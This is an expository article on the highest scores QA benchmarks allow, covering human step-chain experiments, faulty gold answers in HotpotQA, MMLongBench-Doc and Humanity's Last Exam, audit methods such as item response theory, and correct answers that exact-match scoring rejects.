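Su and colleagues planned to use six whole questions but dropped one because its correct answer, Austria, wasn't in the paragraphs supplied. This is reasonable in a study of people's abilities, but an estimate of the ceiling should include the question, because a system would still have to answer it. If everyone had failed it, the average on whole questions would have been about 67% instead of 80%. One faulty question in six is weak evidence of how common they are in the whole dataset, but the other studies remove them too. Min, Wallace and colleagues, for example, left out 4% of the questions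 they categorised because the answers were wrong or ambiguous.

### Why the step scores don't multiply

It is tempting to predict the score of a full chain by multiplying the scores of its steps. If two questions are independent and a system answers one correctly 80% of the time and the other 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time, as *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) works out. For a question with two parts and a combination, Su and colleagues' figures give

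$$0.841\times 0.841\times 0.973\approx 0.69.$$

The product of the three steps is 69%, and including the splitting step would lower it to 54%. But people who answered whole questions were right 80% of the time, 11 points more than the three-step product.

The multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of getting every step right is

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B),$$

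where $A$ and $B$ are correct answers to the two parts, $C$ is a correct combination, and the bar means "given that". If the same people tend to fail both parts, or the same questions have two difficult parts, then $P(B\mid A)$ is higher than 0.841 and the product goes up.

To reach 0.80 this way, the link would have to be so strong that people who got the first part right got the second right 98% of the time, while those who got the first wrong got the second right only 11% of the time. Differences between questions are too small to produce such a link. Accuracy on the single parts ranged from 76.9% to 100% (the range must be over questions, since 76.9% is 30 of the 39 people), and variation of that size could raise the product to about 0.70 at most. A handful of participants who failed almost everything could produce the link, but they would probably have done badly at combining too, and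 hardly anyone did.

Chance may account for some of the gap, because each task used only a few questions. Su and colleagues also never used people's answers to one task as the input to another, so 0.69 is a prediction about an experiment they didn't run. Their instructions for the single parts show the whole question beside the parts, which gives people context they wouldn't have in a strict chain.

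The multiplication also assumes that people have to get every part right. Someone reading the whole question can correct an early mistake. If they confuse two people with similar names, and the paragraph about the one they picked doesn't mention a former band, they can go back and try the other. They may also find the answer without doing the first part.

### Whether a question needs its sub-tasks

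Min, Wallace and colleagues tested this by giving two groups of students the same 200 questions. The first group saw all ten paragraphs for each question, while the second saw nine. The missing paragraph was one of the two that the question writer had used, and the answer was in the other. The second group's F1 was 82.06, only about five points below the first group's 87.37.

One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in a paragraph on bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it.

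They then sorted 100 questions of this linked kind by what a reader needs:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both steps | 27% |
| One step, because the other paragraphs offer no plausible rival answer | 35% |
| One step, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One step, because a single sentence contains everything | 8% |
| Excluded for a wrong or ambiguous gold answer | 4% |

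Even the 27% may overstate how often people need both steps. If about 27% of the 200 questions needed the hidden paragraph, people should have lost many more than five points without it, unless they guessed well, which isn't hard when only two or three names in the text are of the right kind. Comparison questions, however, usually require the reader to look up two facts, and a model that read one paragraph at a time did little better than chance on the ones that clearly required both.

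StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, includes a breakdown of each question into sub-questions. HotpotQA and most earlier multi-hop datasets don't, according to *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the paper that introduced StrategyQA. *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (Liang, Khot and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which people answered 100 StrategyQA questions and could look at the breakdowns if they wanted to. They did so only 14% of the time and got about 87% of the questions right.

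Question-answering systems can also skip steps. To test whether multi-hop systems can answer the simpler questions inside a multi-hop one, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used a program to help write sub-questions and answers for 1,000 HotpotQA questions, then checked them all by hand. They gave the whole questions and the sub-questions to three of the best systems of the time. When a system answered a whole question correctly, it failed at least one of the sub-questions in 49.8% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the system.

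Their breakdown by question makes it possible to check the multiplication directly. All figures are percentages under EM.

| System | Part 1 right | Part 2 right | Product of the two | Both parts right | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 54.6 | 49.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 58.1 |
| DecompRC | 61.0 | 56.8 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 63.1 |
| CogQA | 58.6 | 54.0 | 31.6 | 30.3 | 53.2 |

The systems got both parts right almost exactly as often as multiplication predicts, so their mistakes on the two parts were close to independent. Linked errors therefore can't explain why they answered the whole question correctly nearly twice as often as they got both parts right. The systems must often have reached the answer by another route, and Tang and colleagues found one. In many of the failures, the words around the answer in the text closely resembled the second part of the question. A system asked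 when Guns N' Roses promoted a certain Arnold Schwarzenegger film could find "1999" next to the band's name without knowing which film it was.

Some parts were counted as failed only because the matcher rejected a correct answer. Tang and colleagues also tried accepting answers with enough overlapping words, which lowered the failure rates to between 38% and 49%. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) avoided the problem on 676 HotpotQA questions by having people mark every answer, so that "Nashville, Tennessee" could count when the correct answer was "Nashville". Scoring the steps of a human chain by exact match will also reject some correct answers, and the problem gets worse as the number of steps grows.

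These results mean that a chain is a stricter test than the benchmark. A person or system can get full marks on a whole question while failing one of its parts, so multiplying the step scores is not a safe way to estimate the ceiling. A chain is still useful because reading through the questions that lost marks reveals faulty gold answers and failed matches. Tang and colleagues removed questions with wrong gold answers before testing, so their results can't help find these faults.

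### Ought's experiments on arguments

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have used almost the same design for a different reason. They want people to be able to check arguments too long or technical for any one person to follow, and one idea is to have many people each check a small piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the general project as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from people who can't see the whole problem.

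Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested the idea on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants, who never saw the review, each judged one step at a time. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. The first expert's verdict served as the gold answer.

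Participants who saw only the claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51, so they couldn't tell true from false without evidence. With the full arguments, which averaged 4.2 steps, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. These figures are favourable because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps.

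When every step must pass, wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject a valid argument. If people accept each valid step 90% of the time, independently, they will accept a valid argument of 4.2 steps only about 64% of the time. HotpotQA's readers can often reach the answer despite a failed step, but Ought's judges couldn't, because none of them saw the whole argument.

Ought also classified its failures under a different rule for combining judgments, and the causes closely resemble those in the HotpotQA chain. Of 12 true claims that the method rejected, five were ambiguous to begin with, which is equivalent to a faulty item. In six, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument, which is a problem with how the task was split. A claim could have more than one cause. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of nine false claims that the method accepted.

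One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The quotations seemed to support this because the activists were called "kids" and "brats" in them, but other parts of the review made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate. The judges couldn't see those parts, so they lacked the information they needed, as did the people asked to pick a football game without knowing about the animal race.

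### Datasets with a gold answer for each step

Before running a chain on HotpotQA, researchers have to split the questions into sub-questions and write an answer to each. Some newer datasets include both. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-step questions with a gold answer for every step. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s playwright was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-person committees that a group of seven can form. The answers to the steps are George Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. Ten students reviewed 1,172 candidate questions, corrected the errors they could and rejected the questions they couldn't fix.

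Gu and colleagues used these answers to test language models, rather than people, on the steps separately and as a full chain. The models failed the fourth step 28.3% of the time when they were given the correct answers to the earlier steps, and 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps account for the 4.7-point difference, so most of the errors at the fourth step came from its own difficulty.

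OmanicBench also reverses the HotpotQA pattern. Gu and colleagues designed its questions so that readers couldn't skip steps. Even when models got all four parts of a question right separately, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time when responding directly. Letting them write out their reasoning added 21.9 points. Whether the product of the step scores is too low or too high therefore depends on the dataset.

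In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used a human chain to create the answer key itself. Their 1,315 questions need evidence from an average of 43 Wikipedia pages each. Determining whether women are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones in European countries takes 719 pages. No single worker could reasonably do that, so skilled workers split the questions, ten others answered about 90,000 intermediate questions, and a program did the counting and comparing. The workers also saw the original question, in case a part was ambiguous on its own. That would have helped with the football question, but it makes the steps less separate.

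Wolfson and colleagues concentrated on checking the answer key. They didn't measure how well people do on the finished benchmark, because the questions take too long to answer. For intermediate questions with a single answer, they compared the worker's answer with one from GPT-4o, and if the two disagreed, they asked another worker. For questions with a list of answers, they kept collecting lists until two workers' lists largely overlapped. They also corrected 14% of the splits into intermediate questions and checked the final answers themselves.

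Running another human chain on this benchmark would mostly test whether the same procedure gives the same answers twice. If both groups of workers misunderstood a part in the same way, they would agree and the mistake would stay in the key. Small error rates also add up over long chains. The median question has 23 intermediate questions, and if each answer were independently right 99% of the time, all 23 would be right only 79% of the time. But many of those mistakes wouldn't change the final answer. Getting one party leader wrong, for example, is unlikely to change whether women lead more parties on the left or on the right.

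## Wrong gold answers and faulty questions

Reading the questions that lost points in a human chain finds a few faulty ones, but the samples are small. Measuring how far faults lower the ceiling requires counting them across the whole benchmark, with a rule for deciding which questions are faulty.

### Kinds of faulty item

The simplest kind of annotation error is a wrong gold answer. MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, has a question about the percentage change in Amazon's return allowance from 2016 to 2017. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, a change of -60.3%, but the gold answer left out the minus sign. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected this annotation and 105 others.

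Ten of the benchmark's questions can't be answered because the document they are about is missing from the collection, where a different PDF has its filename. A perfect reader can only report that there is no answer, and is marked wrong.

A question can also leave out a condition that the answer depends on. One question asks for a company's "total debt", but the filing lists short-term borrowings, current maturities, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, and the question writer didn't state which of these to add up. Zhang first reworded the question to ask for all debt plus all lease liabilities. That made it clear that leases counted, but unclear whether to include $41 million of short-term borrowings disclosed in a note, which are literally debt too. The final wording names the balance sheet lines to add up.

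Other questions are complete but still have more than one defensible answer. About a fifth of MMLongBench-Doc's questions are deliberately unanswerable, to catch systems that invent answers. But when a question asks how many cats are on a page that has none, both "0" and "Not answerable" are reasonable. The answer key has 0 for 14 questions of this sort and "Not answerable" for 56 other "how many" questions, some of them almost identical in form. In one brochure, the gold answer is 0 for the dogs and cats on one page and "Not answerable" for the people wearing sunglasses on another. A system that always answers 0, or always declines to answer, will therefore lose points on some of these questions for reasons unrelated to how well it reads.

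Finally, a gold answer can go out of date, as happened with the question about Buddy Hield's team. This happens outside sport too. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-check of a very hard exam for language models, has a category for problems that later theoretical results had invalidated.

These kinds overlap, since a changed fact makes the gold answer wrong and a missing condition usually makes several answers defensible. They lower the ceiling by different amounts. A perfect answerer loses the whole point when the gold answer is wrong or missing, but only part of a point on average when a question has two defensible answers.

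Zhang's corrections show how varied the faults in a single benchmark can be:

| What was wrong | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer isn't what the document supports | 26 |
| The question has a mistake, such as a wrong page, a wrong year or a false premise | 19 |
| The question has two defensible readings | 19 |
| The answer is incomplete | 16 |
| The key has "Not answerable", but the document has an answer | 14 |
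| The document is missing | 10 |
| The key has an answer, but the document doesn't support one | 2 |

Zhang changed the question in 38 cases. Many of the wrong answers were simple mistakes. Someone counted 17 entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because text that wrapped onto a second line looked like a new entry. Others copied a number from the row above or below the right one. Zhang found these copying errors the hardest to spot, because the wrong number is plausible.

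### Wrong or only debatable

A dropped minus sign is clearly an error, but many cases are harder to judge. The best test of what counts as an error comes from Natural Questions, a benchmark built on real search queries. Kwiatkowski and colleagues randomly sampled 139 annotations in which an annotator had selected an answer. Four members of the team, who had written the annotators' guidelines, judged each annotation independently and then met to settle their disagreements.

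They called an answer correct if that was clear beyond a reasonable doubt, and wrong if there was no convincing evidence that it was correct. So "wrong" included answers that might have been true but that the selected passage didn't support. After noticing how many good answers were open to minor objections, they added a middle category, "correct (but debatable)", for answers that could satisfy one reasonable person but that another could doubt.

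| | Correct | Correct but debatable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Short answers | 51% | 33% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as correct, which gives a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. Counting only answers that are correct beyond reasonable doubt lowers these figures to 59% and 51%. The share of faulty short answers is therefore 16% or 49%, depending on whether debatable answers count as correct. The sampling error on the 16% is about six points either way, much smaller than the effect of the definition.

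The experts' middle category reflected a real division among ordinary readers, not just the experts' own indecision. To study how much people vary, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 24 more annotations for each of the 139 examples. The experts had overwhelmingly judged the selected answer correct when more than 80% of the 25 annotators found a long answer on the page, and usually wrong when fewer than 20% did. Debatable answers account for most of the disagreement between those two levels. Kwiatkowski and colleagues accept that an annotator would be justified either way in such cases.

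The 16% applies to single annotations, not to the Natural Questions test set as a whole, where each question has five annotations and a system can match any of them. One wrong annotation there will rarely stop a correct response from scoring, though it may let a wrong response score. HotpotQA has only one worker's answer per question, so a single wrong answer can stop a correct response from scoring. The audit covers only annotations that contain an answer, so it doesn't measure how often annotators overlooked one.

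Even when people check every item, the error rate they find depends on how they decide that a label is wrong. Two teams have relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Guo (2026) compared their results in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. One team drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. By this method, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The other team asked people to accept or reject names that models had proposed, and by the second method 15.7% are wrong. The two sets of results agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

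### Re-checking a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the rate of faulty items is to check every question in a random sample. Yang and colleagues did this for HotpotQA with 100 questions from the validation and test sets. They read the questions to see what kind of reasoning each required, and judged 2% unanswerable.

With only two cases in 100, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The count also covers just one kind of fault. The team was sorting questions by type, so they would have put an answerable question with a wrong gold answer into one of the ordinary categories. The 4% that Min, Wallace and colleagues set aside for wrong or ambiguous answers is a separate measurement of mostly different faults.

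The filter that selected hard questions for HotpotQA's test and validation sets could have concentrated faulty questions there. Yang and colleagues also read 100 of the harder training questions, most of which the model had answered, and again found 2% unanswerable. This is mildly reassuring, although samples this small could easily miss a doubling of the rate. The filter also kept about 40% of the questions it screened, so even if every faulty question survived, their share could have risen by a factor of 2.5 at most.

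*Discrete Reasoning Templates for Natural Language Understanding* reports five wrong labels among its 52 subtraction questions, a rate of 9.6%, with a range of roughly 3% to 21%. This is also a rate for the whole set, because the team checked every question, including those its system had got right.

Two larger, earlier studies are the usual reference points. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) found that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten major benchmarks. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites this error rate as enough to change how models rank. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues had people re-check questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They named the corrected set MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Error rates varied widely between subjects, and in virology 57% of the questions they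 analysed had errors.

Random checking takes a lot of work when faults are rare. To measure a fault rate of 2% to within one percentage point, auditors have to check about 750 questions, of which roughly 735 will have no fault. For hard exams, the checkers must also be specialists. Auditors therefore often use models to choose which questions people check.

### Why flagged items give the wrong rate

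The usual signal is disagreement. If several good models reject the gold answer, either the question is hard or the gold answer is wrong. Checking only these questions finds faults efficiently, but the share of faults among them is not the share in the benchmark. Let $p$ be the share of faulty items in the whole set, $f$ the share of all items that the method flags, and $s$ the share of faulty items that it flags. The share of flagged items that are faulty, $q$, is then

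$$q=\frac{p\,s}{f}.$$

An auditor who checks the flagged items learns $q$ and $f$. To calculate $p$, the auditor also needs $s$, which depends on faults that nobody has found.

ImageNet is useful here because people have relabelled all of it, so every term is known. Guo took 66 image classifiers and looked at the 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Someone who took the 61% for the rate in the whole set would overstate it more than fivefold. Yet these photographs make up only 3.8% of the set, and putting the numbers into the formula gives

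$$s=\frac{q\,f}{p}=\frac{0.61\times 0.038}{0.111}\approx 0.21.$$

About four fifths of the wrong labels were on photographs where at least one classifier's answer matched the label, so checking only the photographs where none matched would miss most of them. A single classifier's answer differs from the label on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Checking every photograph where it differs would catch about 63% of the wrong labels, but would mean checking many more photographs.

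Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the gold answer, and had an automated checker search for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), rejected 653 flags as false alarms and left 107 unresolved. They state that the 23.8% is the precision of the flags, not the error rate of the benchmarks. If the flagging covered all the questions, the confirmed errors come to about 0.5% of them, which is a minimum and probably well below the true rate. Nearly two thirds of the checked flags were false alarms, so changing the gold answer wherever most models disagreed with it would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

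Yuan and colleagues audited 23,250 image-based questions from 18 benchmarks. They found 695 that none of the 12 models they tested ever answered correctly. Manual checks showed that 27.8% of these, about 193, were defective, including some on which the scoring rule can't recognise a correct answer. The rest may simply be hard.

The same study later searched more widely. It removed questions that models could answer without the image and questions that nearly all models got right, which left 8,831. Five rules then flagged 5,477 of these, for instance because the models' most common answer differed from the gold answer or because their answers were widely scattered. Five models judged each flagged question in two rounds, and people reviewed every question that at least three of the models judged defective, confirming 1,569. So at least 1,376 of the defective questions were questions that some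 model had answered "correctly" at least once, about seven times as many as in the set that no model solved. The questions removed at the start never went through this check, so the original 23,250 questions include at least 1,569 defective ones.

The same arithmetic applies when benchmark builders keep only the items that models get wrong, a common way to make a test hard. In Guo's data, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of surviving images halves. Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a benchmark builder wants.

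But a benchmark built from examples that a model got wrong doesn't have to contain more errors than an ordinary one. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one kind of classifier got wrong, and Guo's audit found wrong labels on about 10% of them, no more than in ImageNet itself. Its makers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the classifier had been run. They also let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo applied this rule to ImageNet, 24.1% of the remaining images had wrong labels, compared with the 60.4% that the general pattern predicted.

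### Finding faults from the pattern of many models' answers

Counting how many models disagree with a gold answer treats weak and strong models alike. A gold answer is more suspect when the models that match it are mostly weak. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, May 2026) builds a test on this idea. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The paper applies it to 114 language models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. Others are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses and a label records which one counts as best.

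Their model gives the probability that model $m$ matches the gold answer to item $i$ as

$$P_{im}=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability approaches $c_i$ for very weak models and $d_i$ for very strong ones. If the item has two options and the model guesses, $c_i$ is about one half.

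On a sound item, $d_i$ should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always be right. If the label is wrong, weak models will still match it about half the time by guessing, but strong models will choose the other option, so the curve falls as ability rises and $d_i$ is close to 0. Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities, using mostly items on which better models do better. They then fit each item twice, once with a rising curve ($d_i$ fixed at 1) and once with a falling one ($d_i$ fixed at 0), and compare how well the two explain the answers:

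$$D_i=L_i^{\text{falling}}-L_i^{\text{rising}}.$$

Here $L$ is a curve's log-likelihood averaged over the models, which measures how well the curve fits. If $D_i$ is above zero, the falling curve fits better, and the method flags the item.

This flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled. One asks about business etiquette in Japan, and the response marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

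The 3% error rate for unflagged items applies to a much larger group than the 81% rate for flagged ones. The method scored 19,164 items and left about 18,290 unflagged, and 3% of those is around 550 bad items. The flagged group contains around 710 bad items. On these figures, the method missed over 40% of the bad items, and the error rate in the whole set is between 6% and 7%.

These rates depend on how Land and Bikel decided which labels were bad. They used GPT-5.4 to weigh the judgments of several strong models, and people didn't check the whole set. The method flags a label when strong models disagree with it, and strong models also checked the flags, so the flag and the check will agree on any mistake that strong models share. The method also can't score items on which all the generative models give the same answer. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of these before fitting and separately analysed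 the few that all the models got wrong. Much of the method's success comes from counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the label. Ranking items by that count gives 91.5% mislabelled items in the top 200, only 3.5 points fewer than the full method.

Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and traced the errors to three sources. Most came from rules that builders had used to label items automatically, such as marking a response as better because it met a formatting requirement, even though the other response served the user better. Others came from labels that builders had copied without checking from older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One copied mistake could end up in many variants of a question. The third source was items with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options.

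The study included six reward models, which score other models' responses, usually to guide training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label on 78% of the preference items flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that judges responses on their merits should usually disagree with a wrong label. Skywork's training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, so it may have seen some of the benchmark items or their sources. Its developers may also have tuned it, perhaps unintentionally, to what these benchmarks reward. Land and Bikel can't tell which from the answers alone, but either way the model's score on such items is evidence that it has learned the key rather than that it judges well. Similarly, MTMSN, one of the systems tested on the subtraction questions, gave the same wrong number as the key on three of the five mislabelled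 questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, has all of these difficulties. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it when the best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question could enter only if leading models failed it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and some 13,000 questions went on to two rounds of human review. The guidelines required an objectively correct answer with only one possible reading, but reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

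A model can be marked wrong because a question is too hard for it or because the contributor's own answer is wrong. The model's failure looks the same in both cases, so the exam's reviewers had to distinguish between them, and they had little time to do so.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own search tools, it found that 29 ± 3.7% of them had answers that directly conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding and described a smaller set of questions that FutureHouse had vetted.

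Some of FutureHouse's examples are clearer faults than others. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment, and the gold answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacopoeia as applying that limit only to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. A reader could easily make the mistake after seeing a slide deck on a Californian government website, and AI search tools often repeat it. Models could therefore agree with the wrong gold answer and not flag the error.

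Another question asks what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The gold answer is oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. According to the key for a third question, adult snakeflies feed on nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find any record of this, though that is weaker evidence of an error than a record contradicting the key would be.

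Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, replied in a revision of their paper that was out by September 2025. They had commissioned a new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They argued that 18% is in line with other expert-level benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

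The reply explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. Seven of the 11 points come from the rule for counting dissent. The remaining four are barely larger than the uncertainty in FutureHouse's figure, and the choice of questions also differed. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the questions. If qualified experts can't agree on an answer, the question doesn't have the single objective answer that the guidelines required, and a perfect answerer will sometimes be marked wrong.

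In a study published in February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question was well posed and its answer correct. Several models attempted each question eight times to help identify those that needed closer review, and internal experts made the final decision. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and 668 questions needed no change.

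In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and models generated more. Internal experts then chose or combined these proposals. The repairs had to preserve what each question was meant to test, and 1,143 questions were repaired this way. The other 689 remain uncertain, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

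The figure of 668 out of 2,500 questions, or 27%, understates how many were sound, because some repairs changed only the written explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain group also includes questions that may be good but that the checkers couldn't confirm. Repairs were limited to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where answers are easier to verify. In engineering and the humanities, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers that needed further checking were classed as uncertain, and hardly any as definitely wrong.

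Zhai and colleagues tested leading models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, which allows a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that mattered. Accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or gold answer had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
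|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | 14.44 | 52.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | 18.99 | 48.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.8 | 20.03 | 50.16 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.48 |

About a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that Zhai and colleagues could repair, assuming that scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same. Under that assumption, the gain on the whole exam is the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam and 38.04 on the changed questions, so the share is 26%. The other models in the table give between 24% and 26%. This is close to FutureHouse's 29% for chemistry and biology, although the two teams used different methods and covered different subjects.

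The table also shows that, after the repairs, GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the changed questions correctly but only about 40% of the others. The exam's entry process could explain this. A sound question had to be hard to be accepted, but an easy one could be accepted if its gold answer was wrong, and it becomes easy again once someone corrects the answer. Models also suggested some of the repairs and supplied evidence for others, which may have made the new answers more like those that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, so this is unlikely to account for gains of 30 points or more, but it could account for some of the difference. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but they gained no more than their rivals, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured them.

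Even here, some corrections are open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft will be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original gold answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has watched the technique run could reasonably prefer the original. The original answer to a medical question attributed a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, to damage in the reticular formation. Nobody is likely to defend that answer, because the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

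### Correcting only what a strong system missed

Zhai and colleagues looked at every question, whereas Zhang's corrections to MMLongBench-Doc, published in August 2026, mostly began with questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently without getting credit. This is an efficient way to look for errors. A faulty key lowers a weak system's score only slightly, because the system gets many of these questions wrong anyway, but a strong system loses a point each time it is right and the key is wrong.

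Corrections found by checking a system's misses nearly always help that system. When its answer matches a wrong gold answer, it is marked correct, so nobody checks the question and the error stays in the key. Suppose a benchmark has 100 wrong gold answers, and two systems each answer 60 of these questions correctly, with 40 in common. If an auditor checks the first system's misses and corrects those 60 gold answers, the first system's score rises by 60 questions and the second's by only 40, although both answered the same number correctly.

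The 106 corrections are 9.8% of the benchmark's 1,082 annotations. Zhang acknowledges that the benchmark's overall error rate is unmeasured and that measuring it would require an audit of a uniform random sample. The 9.8% is best read as a minimum. Questions that involve counting or listing are the least thoroughly checked, and in about 95 of them a capable system's answer differs from the key but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong. He documented those and left them unchanged.

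## Correct answers marked wrong

Even if every gold answer were correct, the ceiling would still be below 100%, because a matcher can reject a correct response to a sound question. People phrase the same correct answer in different ways, and the answer key usually lists only one or a few phrasings.

Natural Questions has an extreme case. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, they got 11 distinct short answers, all correct. The annotators had to select words from a Wikipedia page, so they weren't even free to choose their own wording. Six selected "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six wanted something more precise, such as a phrase beginning "through the semilunar pulmonary valve into the left and right main pulmonary arteries". The other five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. (These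 groups allow for at most nine different wordings, so the count of 11 probably treats the same words in different places on the page as separate answers.)

HotpotQA stores one person's answer to each question. Suppose that one of the 20 annotators who gave a short answer had written the gold answer, and another of the 20 then responded to the question. Normalisation removes "the", so "the lungs" and "lungs" form one group of eight, and "to the lungs" is a group of six. If the six longer phrases are all different, the chance of an exact match is

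$$\frac{8\times 7+6\times 5}{20\times 19}\approx 0.23.$$

Both people are right, but exact match (EM) marks the second person wrong 77% of the time. When the gold answer is "to the lungs", token F1 gives "lungs" 0.67 and the phrase about the pulmonary arteries 0, because that phrase contains neither "to" nor "lungs".

Most questions get less varied answers. Across all the questions that 25 people annotated, the most popular short answer accounts for 64% of the short-answer annotations, and the three most popular account for 90%. An answer key with only the most popular answer would miss about a third of what annotators select, although some of those selections are wrong and others differ only by an article such as "the".

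Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, sorted 493 responses that people had judged correct but EM had rejected. Their examples include these differences:

| Difference | Examples of answers that people accepted |
|---|---|
| Another form of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Extra words | "Gospel of Luke" and "in the Gospel of Luke" |
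| Punctuation | "s-block" and "s block" |
| Rounding | "3.97 degrees" and "about 3.99 degrees" |
| Level of detail | "Orlando, Florida" and "Camping World Stadium", for where the Citrus Bowl takes place |
| A valid answer missing from the key | "the United States Postal Service", as an example of a government monopoly |

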